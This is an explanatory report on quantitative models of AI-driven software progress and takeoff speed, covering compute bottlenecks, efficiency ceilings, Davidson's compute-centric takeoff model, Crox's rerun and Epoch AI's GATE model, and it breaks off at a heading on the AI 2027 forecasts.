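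The following figures show research effort relative to its starting value when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Both inputs start at 1 and have equal weights.

| σ | Labour × 100 | Labour × 10,000 | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 0.87 | 6.8 | 23 | about 100 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 10 | 100 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit |

At σ = 0.5, even unlimited AI labour can at most double research effort. At σ = 0.87, close to the median that METR reports for the AI Futures Model, the limit is about fifty times higher. A modest departure from Cobb-Douglas therefore matters little over the first tenfold or hundredfold increase in labour, but a great deal over an increase of many orders of magnitude.

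*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) derives the resulting conditions for accelerating growth, which depend on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still λ > β. If σ equals 1, only the labour part of research effort feeds back, so the condition is λα > β, or α × r > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort has an upper limit, and growth can accelerate without end only if β is negative, meaning that percentage gains become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then produce an explosion without any AI.

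The Cobb-Douglas condition is strict enough to reverse the result of the earlier example. If labour and compute have equal weights and total research effort doubles every year, efficiency growth of 3x a year gives α × r = 0.8, so automated research slows down over time, while growth of 6x gives 1.3, so it accelerates. The threshold is 4x a year, which is well within the range that forecasters dispute.

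Forecasters don't agree on which form is more realistic. Thomas Kwa, who built METR's model, asked Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project why that group had not used Cobb-Douglas. Lifland answered, in Kwa's account, that it would implausibly give infinite progress from infinite compute and a fixed number of people. Kwa finds this less strange, because he thinks developers with infinite compute could reach superintelligence in days or weeks, and could then develop algorithms in months that would take people billions of years at today's compute levels. His stronger argument is that the ratio of labour to compute changes by a factor of only 10 to 100 over the period his model covers, which is too little for the choice to matter much. That argument doesn't apply to a takeoff in which labour grows a millionfold on fixed hardware.

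Modellers must also decide what to count as experiment compute. Whitfill and Wu's main version counts operations. Their alternative counts how many experiments near the size of the largest training run a developer can run, which is research compute divided by the compute of that run. Better software does not raise this number, because it makes the experiments and the largest run more efficient in the same proportion. If research depends on such experiments, a developer can't make up for a shortage of chips by improving its algorithms. *GATE* uses total R&D spending as its research input, so it doesn't need a measure of experiment compute.

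A CES function can also combine research tasks. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that treating research effort as a single quantity lets enough weak researchers replace any strong one. That would mean some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, AI can do only some research tasks, and the tasks complement one another. Software progress raises both efficiency, the output per unit of compute on tasks AI can do, and capability, the share of tasks it can do at all. Each has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1 for acceleration to continue. If only efficiency improves, the remaining human tasks limit progress, and if only capability improves, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks. The model includes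 only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the condition doesn't account for any shortage of compute for experiments.

### Two ways to impose a ceiling

None of these equations sets a maximum for S. The simplest way to add one is a hard stop, where the law of motion applies unchanged until S reaches the ceiling, and growth then drops to zero. A hard stop is easy to program and explain, but it makes progress fastest just before growth stops.

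The other remedy is to reduce returns gradually as software efficiency approaches the ceiling. Forethought subtracts a fixed amount from r each time efficiency doubles, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling. Halfway there, measured in OOMs, r has fallen by half. Progress stops accelerating when r falls below 1, long before efficiency reaches the ceiling. If the ceiling is 10 OOMs away, this happens after 3.7 OOMs when r starts at 1.6, and after 6.1 OOMs when it starts at 2.6.

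Software progress reaches a much higher peak speed under a hard stop than under fading returns. With r = 1.6, λ = 1, AI labour as the only input and the ceiling again 10 OOMs away, progress under a hard stop is nearly 5,000 times faster just before the ceiling than at the start. Under fading returns, it peaks at six or seven times its starting speed. Both versions end at the same level of efficiency, so a forecaster who reports only the ceiling leaves out most of what determines how fast the takeoff is.

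Forethought concedes that its rule could be wrong in either direction. Returns might collapse early if the remaining gains need experiments too large for the available hardware, or they might hold up until the last order of magnitude before the ceiling, S_max. The logistic curve, which Ord uses to illustrate a plateau, is close to the second possibility. It multiplies growth by (1 − S/S_max), so growth is only 10% lower when S is a tenth of S_max.

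### Notation

The published models use different symbols for the same quantities:

| Source | Software efficiency | Research effort | Difficulty exponent | Parallel penalty | Progress accelerates if |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | A | R | β, or 1 − φ | λ | – |
| Epoch AI | A | E | β | λ | r = λ/β > 1 |
| *GATE* | S | I (R&D spending) | φ_S | λ_S | – |
| Forethought | S | R | β | λ | r_cog = λα/β > 1 |
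| METR | S | R | β | α + ζ | – |
| Whitfill and Wu | A | F | 1 − φ | λ | φ + λ > 1 (for σ > 1) |
| Ord | A | L | β | λ | r = 1 + λ − β > 1 |

φ is the easiest symbol to misread, because a larger φ_S makes further gains harder in GATE, while a larger φ makes them easier in Whitfill and Wu's paper. Ord's r and Epoch AI's r have the same threshold but differ everywhere else. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.63, Epoch AI's r is 1.6 and Ord's is 1.4. METR uses no separate λ, because its exponents on labour (α) and compute (ζ) already include the parallel penalty, and their sum corresponds to λ.

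## The compute-centric takeoff model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, published in 2023, builds on Cotra's biological anchors model. Open Philanthropy's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* describes two major changes. Hardware and software progress respond to research spending through the semi-endogenous growth law, and AI systems well short of human level do part of the research. An AI that can do a fifth of all cognitive work therefore helps build the AI that can do the rest.

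Davidson measures takeoff from 20% to full automation of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. He defines AGI as AI that can readily perform practically all of these tasks. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably adapt their workflows to the AI, and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who does it.

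### The requirement and the gap

Davidson's central estimate is that training AGI with 2020 algorithms would take 10³⁶ FLOP. He starts from Cotra's median of 10³⁵ FLOP for transformative AI and raises it by one order of magnitude because he thinks AGI is harder. His estimate therefore depends on the same comparisons with the brain as hers.

The effective compute gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks than AI that can do 20% of them. Davidson's best guess is 4 OOMs, which puts the 20% level at 10³² FLOP. In his full *Takeoff speeds report*, he ranks the gap second only to the AGI requirement among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain. He pictures the tasks as a landscape under rising water, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Each task's area is its economic value, and its height is the compute needed to automate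 it. The gap is how far the water must rise to go from covering a fifth of the landscape to covering all of it.

The evidence for a large gap is that some tasks are much easier for AI than others. In one extrapolation, GPT language models need 4 to 5 OOMs more compute to master the hardest of a set of language benchmarks than to master the easiest. Davidson subtracts 1 or 2 OOMs because newer training methods get more from each increase in compute, then adds 2 because work in the economy varies more than language tests do, which gives about 5. Training methods also differ in how much compute they need. AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, has about as many parameters as GPT-1 but took about 4 OOMs more compute to train.

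Comparisons between brains suggest a smaller gap. Human brains have roughly three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains, which Davidson converts into 1 to 2 OOMs of training compute. He also estimates that a 10% larger brain might add 4.5 IQ points among people. He extrapolates this to about 110 points for a model ten times larger, which needs about 100 times more training compute, and he thinks that is enough to cross the whole gap. He acknowledges that such comparisons put intelligence on a single scale and ignore AI's uneven strengths. He also expects partial automation to be awkward because the tasks in a job interlock, so AI may do little of a job until it can do nearly all of it.

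Davidson would not be surprised if the gap were as small as 1 OOM or as large as 8. His estimate also depends on how much compute AGI requires. If AGI needs only 10³⁰ FLOP, there is less room between present systems and AGI, so he lowers his estimate to 2 or 3 OOMs. If it needs 10³⁸ FLOP or more, he raises it to 5 or 6.

The model's code places the remaining tasks on a fixed curve. With the best-guess values, automation begins at 10³⁰ FLOP and then reaches 5% of tasks at about 10³⁰·⁶, 20% at 10³² and 50% at about 10³³·⁷. The other half of tasks are automated over the last 2.3 orders of magnitude, up to 10³⁶ FLOP.

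If AI did not speed up research, effective compute would take 11 years to grow by 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) at Cotra's initial growth rate of 0.36 OOM a year, and 15 years at the later rate of 0.26. John Crox, who reran Davidson's model in 2025, puts growth in its original interactive version at about 2.5x a year and the measured rate at about 12x. At those rates, the same growth would take 10 and 3.7 years, respectively. At the 3.6x and 10.7x in Alexander's retrospective, it would take 7.2 and 3.9 years.

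### From research input to software efficiency

The software module starts with human labour. Davidson assumes that real spending on software research grows at about 20% a year until investors, companies and governments "wake up" to AI's economic potential, and at about 25% afterwards. In the code, the wake-up happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks in the economy. His growth rates are continuous, so 25% means a factor of e^0.25, or 1.28, each year. The model has 1.6 million people working on AI software in 2022. Davidson says this is 10 to 100 times too many, but that the error hardly matters because training compute nearly always determines when AI takes over a task, not the number of workers to replace.

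AI labour comes from the effective compute that developers use to run AI systems on software research. After the wake-up, developers rapidly increase this compute to about 10% of the world's total. AI takes over a research task once the largest training run has passed that task's threshold and there are enough chips to replace the people doing it. Davidson estimates that, with 2020 algorithms, running an AI takes 10¹⁵ FLOP a second for tasks at the 20% level and 10¹⁷ for the hardest. He also gives AGI a one-off advantage of about 60x over human researchers, because it can think faster, needs no sleep and can consist entirely of copies of the best performer.

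Human and AI labour combine task by task. In the simplest version,

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

where I is research input, L human labour, C the effective compute running AI researchers, and f the share of research tasks that AI performs. When f is 0, people do everything. As f rises towards 1, research input becomes proportional to C, which grows much faster than the number of researchers.

This is the Cobb-Douglas form, which has no hard bottleneck. The full model uses a CES function over tasks, with a substitution parameter ρ of −0.5 for research, equivalent to an elasticity of substitution σ of 0.67. If AI does a fifth of the tasks and people spread themselves over the rest, even unlimited AI labour can raise research input only about twofold. If AI does half the tasks, the limit is eightfold. The tasks that AI cannot yet do increasingly limit research input until AI can do them too.

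Davidson's guesses for this stage are more modest. By the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the economy, he expects it to have automated 20% to 40% of tasks in AI research, speeding that research up 1.3 to 1.8 times. Most of the speedup comes from moving people to the remaining tasks. With 20% of tasks automated, the same staff can put 1.25 times as much work into each of the others, and with 40% automated, 1.67 times as much.

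The model represents experiment compute as a constant share of research tasks that only physical computing power can perform. The input to these tasks grows with the number and speed of chips but not with software efficiency, so better algorithms do not relieve a compute shortage. The model does not cover every delay that experiments might cause, and Davidson warns that his simulated doubling times leave out such bottlenecks.

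Cumulative research input then raises software efficiency at a rate set by r, the returns to software R&D. Davidson estimated r by comparing the growth rates of efficiency and research input. Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image classification is equivalent to efficiency growth of 52% a year, and a dissertation by Tamay Besiroglu, based on counts of authors and their salaries, suggests that research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year. The ratio is about 2.5, which Davidson halved to 1.25 because he accepted Cotra's argument that progress towards AGI would be slower than on a well-defined benchmark. The input data are uncertain enough to give the same value without that argument, since Besiroglu's data show growth of 42% a year for research on graphs, and 52 divided by 42 is about 1.25.

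The parallel penalty λ applies to each year's input before it is added to the cumulative total. In Davidson's notation, r excludes the penalty, so progress accelerates if r × λ is above 1. The historical data fix that product, so the choice of λ doesn't affect how likely acceleration is. A stronger penalty does delay the response when spending speeds up.

The ceiling slows progress by reducing the returns to research. For hardware, r falls towards zero as chips approach physical limits, and Davidson expects returns to software research to fall over time too. Until they do, software efficiency could rise by many orders of magnitude on existing chips in the months after AGI.

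| Input | Conservative | Best guess | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Growth in human research spending after wake-up | 15% | 25% | 40% |
| Resulting growth in software efficiency, before automation | 1.1x a year | 1.4x a year | 7.4x a year |

The values for r are the bounds and centre that Davidson used in his simulations. For spending, he would be surprised by anything beyond the outer values. The last row multiplies r by spending, so its outer cases are more extreme than those of either input alone.

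### One year of research

Suppose AI performs a quarter of software research tasks, human research spending grows at 25% and effective compute at 100%, or 2.7x a year. These are round numbers that Davidson uses himself. In the simple version of the model, research input grows at

0.75 × 25% + 0.25 × 100% = 44%

AI contributes 25 percentage points of this, equal to the growth rate of human spending. Davidson therefore treats roughly 25% as the share at which AI becomes the larger source of growth, though he thinks 35% may be more realistic once bottlenecks are included.

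Growth in software efficiency speeds up gradually because efficiency depends on cumulative input. If input has long grown at 25% a year, the total at the start of the year equals four years of work at the current pace. Over the year, researchers add another 1.25 years' worth, which raises the total by a factor of 1.31. With r at 1.25, software efficiency rises by a factor of 1.31^1.25, or 1.41. People alone would have raised it by a factor of 1.37.

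| r | People only | First year with a quarter automated | Same input growth, after the lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.4x |
| 1.25 | 1.4x | 1.4x | 1.7x |
| 2.5 | 1.9x | 2.0x | 3.0x |
| 5 | 3.5x | 3.9x | 8.9x |

The calculation holds constant the share of tasks that AI performs and the growth rate of effective compute, but both change in the full simulation. Better software makes the largest training run more effective, so AI can perform more tasks. It also lets the same chips run more AI researchers on tasks already automated. Automation contributes little in its first year, but growth later compounds through both effects.

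The contribution is much larger once AI can do all the research. Davidson supposes that training AGI took 10³² FLOP and four months, and that developers then use a tenth of the training hardware to run 100 million AI researchers at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second each. Suppose diminishing returns mean that doubling software efficiency by then takes 4 million researcher-years, a hundred times his estimate for the early 2020s. Dividing that by the number of researchers gives a doubling time of about two weeks. Davidson says about a month, and adds that bottlenecks from experiments start to matter at such speeds.

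Davidson's r of 1.25 is slightly above 1, the threshold for accelerating progress when AI labour is the sole input. In the Cobb-Douglas version, if physical compute stopped growing, giving experiments a weight of 20% would remove that margin, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Davidson returned to this fixed-compute case in papers for Forethought in 2025. The case matters less for the date of AGI in the Full Takeoff Model, because chips also improve and increase in number.

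### Dates and sensitivity

With every input at its best-guess value, the model predicts that AI will be able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks by about 2036 and all of them by about 2040. The model's date for full automation is also reported as 2043, which is the median over many simulations with randomly drawn inputs. The two dates for full automation can differ because raising an input may shift the date by a different amount than lowering it equally.

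In the Open Philanthropy summary, Davidson gives his own probabilities for the length of takeoff, assuming AGI arrives by 2100. He puts about 25% on less than a year, 50% on less than three years and 80% on less than ten. If his median requirement were 10³¹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, the chance of takeoff in under a year would rise to about 40%, and in under three years to 70%. In the simulations, having AI do research shortens takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

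The predicted AGI date is only modestly sensitive to r, the returns to software research, partly because software is only one of three sources of effective compute. Raising r from 1.25 to 2.5, which undoes Davidson's adjustment to the image-classification data, brings AGI forward by about three years and also speeds up takeoff. Returns matter more for what happens around AGI, though they are not the only factor. Davidson reports that software efficiency almost always doubles in under six months by the time AGI arrives, including in runs where r is too low for software to keep accelerating by itself.

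Slides titled *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* show how late the acceleration comes in the median case:

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of software efficiency (years) | Equivalent yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.3x |
| 5 | 2.4 | 1.3x |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.8x |
| 1 | 0.2 | 32x |

A forecaster who watched only the rate of software progress would see almost nothing unusual until about two years before the end.

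The slides also contain a simpler calculation with faster starting rates. Over the preceding decade, effective compute grew by about 1 OOM a year, of which software contributed 0.4. During takeoff, it grows by 1.3 OOMs a year, of which software contributes 0.8, as AI accelerates research and spending growth slows. At that rate, a gap of 3.5 OOMs takes about three years. The aggressive case, with a gap of 1 OOM and growth of 2 OOMs a year, takes six months, and the conservative case, with a gap of 8 OOMs and growth of 0.5 a year, takes 16 years. The two versions give similar takeoff lengths even though the slides' 0.4 OOM a year for past software progress is about three times the full report's pace before AI contributes.

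A wider gap can also make AGI arrive sooner, even though takeoff lasts longer. If the requirement for AGI stays at 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap grows, AI can automate the first 20% of tasks with less compute, which gives it longer to accelerate research before AGI.

### Crox's rerun

Crox changed two things in the interactive model. He first raised the growth rates to match Epoch AI's measurements of 4 to 5x a year for physical training compute and about 3x a year for software efficiency. This change alone moved full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. The shift is weak evidence about the effect of software by itself, because Crox raised the hardware and software inputs together.

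His second change lowered the compute requirement. He judged that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute, measured against 2022 algorithms. He then applied a gap of 6 OOMs between 1% and full automation to get a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly 4 OOMs below Davidson's. This change alone moved the date to 2032. With both changes, the model gives late 2028.

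| Run | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Davidson's best guess | about 2040 |
| Epoch AI's compute and algorithm rates only | late 2034 |
| Lower compute requirement only | 2032 |
| Both changes | late 2028 |

The requirement therefore matters more than the growth rates in this comparison, and it rests on weaker evidence. Crox cites tests of AI systems on research and programming tasks and interviews with researchers, but he admits that 2.5% is hard to ground in data and that 0.25% or 15% would change the forecast substantially. The requirement also depends on a software rate, because Crox expressed recent models in 2022 terms by multiplying their physical compute by Epoch AI's 3x a year. A slower rate would have given those models less effective compute, which would also have lowered the requirement.

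Crox also had to decide why software was improving so quickly. He left r at 1.25 and raised the growth of research input to 2.4x a year, since 2.4^1.25 is about 3. If he had kept Davidson's 20% growth in research input, r would have had to be about 5.5, just above the top of Davidson's range. Both choices reproduce the same past trend, but the higher r makes progress accelerate much more sharply once AI does the research, so Crox's choice is the more cautious one for takeoff. In his updated run, software efficiency still rises by 6 to 7 OOMs in the two years around full automation, and the effective compute of the largest training runs rises by about 10 OOMs.

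The 2030 date often cited for the rerun is a mean across several scenarios, whose central dates run from 2026 to 2035. Crox calculated these scenarios partly outside the model to allow for limits on spending. In the slowest scenario, AI can do only 1% of AI research tasks at the start, the gap from there to full automation is 8 orders of magnitude, and software efficiency grows 1.5x a year.

### Objections to the model

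*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* contains the most detailed criticism of the module's inputs. In it, a reviewer of Davidson's report objects to treating algorithmic progress as a multiplier that is the same at every scale, citing the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM as a counterexample. By the reviewer's calculation, moving from runs of about 10²⁴ FLOP to runs of 10³⁶ would make the gain from that one advance about 150 times larger than a fixed multiplier suggests. Three such advances would make the error several millionfold. Davidson acknowledges that some improvements save more compute in larger runs, which might make the requirement for AGI fall faster than the one for image classification. He weighs this against Cotra's reasons for expecting slower progress and still halves the measured rate. The reviewer's figure extrapolates a single comparison across 12 OOMs,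 so it is stronger evidence that the multiplier can change with scale than it is for the size of the change.

The reviewer also thinks Davidson underestimates the gap. Its size depends on how much harder the hardest economically useful task is for AI than the easiest, and progress within one domain, such as Go, is weak evidence about that. Brain comparisons provide at most a lower bound, and averaging several lower bounds does not produce a best estimate. In the published text, Davidson now describes several of these figures as low-end estimates and gives more weight to differences between domains, but his overall guess is still about 4 orders of magnitude. A larger gap would make takeoff slower than the takeoff model predicts, but the reviewer expects a faster one because a new technique could produce a sudden jump. An example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes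 out intermediate steps. The takeoff model cannot represent such jumps because it assumes smooth software progress.

Another objection is that the version under review turned off the option to substitute runtime compute for training compute, although its results were very sensitive to it. Developers can often get better results from a trained model by letting it compute for longer, so abundant chips could make up for too small a training run. Davidson finds in his sensitivity analysis that this trade-off could lead to full automation of software research much earlier, and his later best-guess settings include it.

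Deployment delays are harder to add. In the model, a better algorithm starts helping researchers immediately. Davidson accounts for the difficulty of reorganising work partly by narrowing the gap, arguing that AI will do little of a job until it can do nearly all of it. The reviewer replies that this may get the total duration right but the path wrong, because delays limit acceleration in the same way as Ord's generation time. Davidson expects delays to be short in AI research, where companies have strong incentives to use their own systems and regulation is lighter. This defence is reasonable for the software module but much weaker for the wider economy.

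The curve between automation levels creates a different problem, because raising the compute requirement for AGI can lower the requirement for early automation. Suppose new evidence raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP but leaves the 20% level at 10³². The code stretches the whole curve when the gap between these levels widens, so the compute needed for 5% automation falls from about 10³⁰·⁶ to 10²⁹·⁵. The investor "wake-up" then comes about two and a half years earlier, only because the hardest tasks have become harder. Davidson argues that if tasks bunch together above the 20% level, they should bunch together below it too. But he also expects the distance from 1% to 20% to be at least as large as the distance from 20% to 100%, and the curve makes it only about half as large.

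The same dependence weakens his conclusion that, for a given requirement, a slower takeoff means earlier AGI. He can widen the gap in the model without changing anything else, but whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make it harder for AI to replace human researchers. With the gap widened to 7 OOMs, ρ lowered to −1.25 and the runtime trade-off turned off, the model gives a slower takeoff and a later date for AGI.

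The list of tasks also changes as the economy grows. Davidson suggests lowering ρ, so that the remaining human tasks matter more, and including any new tasks in the requirement for AGI. The requirement then depends on which tasks exist when AGI arrives, and therefore on the timeline the model is supposed to predict. A broader objection is that "percentage of tasks" may not describe AI capability well. Davidson replies that he knows of no better way to represent continuous progress, and that a sceptic can treat the percentage as an arbitrary scale from present systems to AGI.

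The reviewer also asked for a sensitivity analysis that varies inputs together instead of one at a time, and for a test of the model, such as starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the following decade. Crox's comparison of growth rates is a partial test of this kind. Effective compute grew far faster than in Davidson's original settings, but the comparison does not show whether software research has higher returns than he assumed or has received much more input.

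## Epoch's GATE model

Davidson sets the growth of research spending in advance. In *GATE*, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model that Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary decision-maker called a social planner chooses the spending. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, AI chips, hardware research and software research. The planner foresees how far automation will go and picks the plan that gives a typical household the best consumption over time, with less weight on later consumption. Spending on software research therefore depends on the future gains from automation.

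### The software equation

Software efficiency in *GATE* follows Jones's law with a ceiling:

g_S = θ × I^λ × S^(−φ) × (1 − log S ÷ log S_max)

I is yearly spending on software research, φ is the difficulty exponent, and θ is a constant that Epoch AI fits to the starting growth rate. S equals 1 at the start of 2025. The last factor is the share of OOMs left below the ceiling, S_max. With a ceiling of 10,000, it cuts growth by a quarter once S reaches 10 and by half once S reaches 100. Hardware efficiency follows an equation of the same form.

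The paper and the playground, an interactive version of the model on the web, have different defaults:

| Input | Paper | Playground |
|---|---|---|
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| φ | 0.32 | 0.112 |
| Returns to software R&D (r = λ/φ) | 0.44 | 1.25 |
| Ceiling | 10⁴ in the table of defaults, 10⁵ in the text | 10⁴ |
| Starting spending | $5 billion a year | $5 billion a year |
| Starting growth in S | 70% a year | 70% a year |

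The research input is money. Epoch AI starts from a λ of 0.4 for human labour, estimated from the chess program Stockfish, and multiplies it by 0.35 because labour grows less than proportionally with spending. Doubling the budget buys about 27% more research labour, which speeds up progress by 10%. The paper adjusts λ this way but leaves φ at its value for labour, so returns fall from 1.25 to 0.44. The playground applies 1.25 directly to money. If the 1.25 describes returns to labour, the paper's conversion is consistent and the playground overstates the returns to spending.

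AI labour does not appear in the equation. Automation helps software research only by making the world richer, which gives the planner more to spend. *GATE* defends using money in the equation partly on the grounds that labour will matter less as AI takes over research. But once chips can run AI researchers, research labour should grow almost in proportion to the budget. λ should then rise, but the model holds it constant.

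The starting growth rate corresponds to a halving time of about 16 months, as in Hernandez and Brown's study. Epoch AI prefers this to faster estimates because narrow benchmarks probably overstate progress towards general automation. Cotra chose an even slower rate for the same reason.

Epoch AI calls the ceiling "highly speculative". A theoretical estimate of the smallest network that could fit a standard set of images suggests that 10 OOMs of improvement were possible on that task. Comparing Davidson's requirement for AGI with the computation in 30 years of human life suggests 12. The default of 4 OOMs comes from a cruder argument, that software has gained about 4 since 2014 and will more likely than not gain as much again. In the playground's documentation, Epoch AI considers anything from 2 to 12 OOMs plausible.

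### From a larger software budget to the next one

If the planner doubles the software budget in the first year, from $5 billion to $10 billion, growth in S rises from 70% to 77%, so S ends the year at 1.77 instead of 1.70. This makes the world's effective compute 4% larger, because better software improves every chip already installed, whereas better hardware improves only new ones. Spending another $5 billion on chips, on top of the model's initial $200 billion a year, would add only about half a percent, because the cost of new capacity rises steeply when chip production expands quickly.

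The planner then splits effective compute between training AI and running it. GATE treats all training as one continuous run, whose size determines which tasks AI can do. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start. Past a threshold, each further OOM of training adds about 15 percentage points, until AI can do everything at 10³⁶·⁵ FLOP. If the extra 4% carries through to the largest run, AI can do about 0.3 percentage points more tasks.

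The gain also raises the effective compute for running models by 4%, so the planner can put 4% more "digital workers" on each automated task. Models can also do tasks up to 2.5 OOMs beyond their training by computing for longer. The extra compute this takes rises with the square of the shortfall, so a training run that is 4% larger reduces the compute needed for these tasks by 8%.

Human and digital workers then combine with capital to produce output. Tasks complement one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6. If AI supplied unlimited labour for half of all tasks, everyone worked on the other half, and capital stayed the same, output would be about three times what people alone could produce. The planner can invest part of the increase in more chips and research.

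This loop has little effect on software. Even if the planner spent the world's entire output, $110 trillion a year, on software research, S would grow only about four times as fast as it does at the start. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, conclude that a software intelligence explosion, as people usually imagine it, is not possible in GATE. Gaining several OOMs of software efficiency in a year would require the whole economy to grow by more than 1,000% a year.

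### The default forecast and what changes it

With the default settings, the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output, and the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, consider that growth rate extremely unlikely. Growth can pass 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and passes 30% a year when AI can do roughly 50% to 70%.

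Potlogea and Ho tried to moderate these results with three optional settings. One makes the planner undervalue research, as a company does when its competitors share the benefits. Another gives investors a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks. The last prevents workers from moving out of automated tasks. With all three on, growth is 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks and still exceeds 30% around full automation.

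Undervaluing research hardly changes investment in 2025. The small λ may be part of the reason, since dividing research spending by ten reduces the growth it produces by only 28%. Adding investor uncertainty lowers AI investment to about 15% of world output.

What Epoch AI has found about the technical inputs is more qualitative. In Epoch AI's experience, the most important are the compute requirement for full automation, the range of compute over which automation rises, and the returns to hardware and software research. It planned a fuller sensitivity analysis. The software equation alone gives some idea of how much its own inputs matter. The following table applies it in yearly steps to find software efficiency after ten years:

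| Returns and ceiling | Spending stays at $5 billion | Spending rises at once to $500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1.25, ceiling 10⁴ (playground) | 42 | 190 |
| r = 0.44, ceiling 10⁴ (paper) | 21 | 60 |
| r = 1.25, ceiling 10² | 23 | 53 |
| r = 1.25, ceiling 10¹² | 65 | 470 |
| Fixed trend of 1.7x a year | 200 | 200 |

The ceiling matters within a decade because it slows growth from the start. But even the difference between 53 and 470 is slightly less than 1 OOM, or about 14 percentage points of tasks on the default curve. The requirement for full automation is far more uncertain, ranging from 10³³ to 10⁴¹ FLOP in the paper.

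### Do modest returns lead to broad automation?

Epoch AI's announcement of *GATE* claims that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world can build up enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It also predicts that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level when GATE was announced.

A rough calculation with the default values supports the claim about automation, but mostly for reasons that have little to do with research. AI can do half of all tasks at 10³³·² FLOP, 7.5 OOMs above the largest training run at the start. Letting models compute for longer when they run supplies 2.5 of these OOMs. The planner can gain another 2 in the first year by putting half of the world's AI compute into a single training run. Even if neither hardware nor software ever improved, spending $10 trillion a year on chips would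 close the remaining 3 OOMs in eight or nine years. At only $200 billion a year, AI could still do a little over 40% of tasks after two decades.

Research returns matter more for the remaining tasks. After 20 years of spending $10 trillion a year on unchanged chips, the training run would be more than 100 times too small for full automation. If full automation requires 10⁴¹ FLOP, the run would be about 100 times too small to automate even half of all tasks. The claim about "most tasks" is therefore a weak test of the software equation and does not extend to full automation.

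The result also depends heavily on pooling compute. *GATE* cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely limit training runs above about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ FLOP. In the example without research, the run needed for half of all tasks is within that range, at about 5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. AI that can do a task may also need too much computation to be used widely. If it needs the maximum extra computation to do the hardest task within its reach, half of the world's chips in this example would run fewer than a million digital workers on that task.

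The investment result is weaker evidence about what will happen. Potlogea and Ho attribute it to the value of full automation, which would capture much of the roughly $50 trillion a year that workers earn worldwide. If investors believed this, they should already be spending trillions. Potlogea and Ho suggest that regulation, taxes, the cost of robots and investors' caution may be holding spending back, but they cannot identify the main reason. They take the gap between modeled and actual investment as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but it is also evidence that the model leaves out something investors know.

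### Reviews and limitations

Ben Golub, an economist who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, particularly praises its distinction between software progress, which improves all chips, and hardware progress, which improves only new ones. He also asks how the conclusions would change if the 16-month doubling of software efficiency were the early, exponential-looking part of a logistic curve. GATE's ceiling already slows growth, earlier than a logistic curve with the same maximum would. But if the true maximum is much lower than 10,000, progress will slow sooner than the default predicts.

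Golub also questions the assumption that companies spend too little on research. Companies ignore some of the benefits their research brings to others, but they also ignore risks such as dangerous weapons, and a race for a monopoly could make them spend too much. He recommends studying taxes and subsidies, which could change research spending and therefore the path of S. He also thinks the trade-off between training and running models, which accounts for 2.5 OOMs in the calculation above, is not explained well enough. Another reviewer, Greenblatt, thinks GATE is better than Davidson's model at representing how income from automation is reinvested in chip factories.

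Epoch AI accepts that a single measure of effective compute hides important differences between algorithmic improvements. One may reduce the compute needed for existing tasks, another may make new tasks possible, and some save more compute at larger scales. *GATE* also leaves out limits on training data, which could make its dates too early, and technological progress outside AI, which could make its growth forecasts too low. Epoch AI presents the results as conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and considers the qualitative patterns more reliable than the numbers. Because the program that searches for the best plan can go wrong, Epoch AI advises users to change the inputs slightly and check surprising results.

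### When investment can respond

In a model with a fixed trend, slower software progress delays automation by an amount that can be calculated directly from the growth rates. In GATE, it also raises the cost of reaching a given capability, and the planner can choose to pay it. If research were half as productive, so that θ fell by half, restoring the original growth rate in the first year would take about 140 times the spending, because 2^(1/0.14) is roughly 140. That is about $700 billion a year, enormous for a research field but less than 1% of world output. The planner could buy more chips instead. If automation became too expensive or distant, the planner might cut AI investment altogether, and the delay would be longer than the fixed trend implies.

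The planner cannot sustain software progress for long by spending more, because further gains become harder and the ceiling gets closer. With the playground's values, spending must immediately rise a hundredfold to keep software efficiency near its original trend for ten years. With the paper's values, the same increase leaves efficiency at less than a third of the trend. The planner can therefore respond mainly through chips.

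## The AI 2027 forecasts of April 2025

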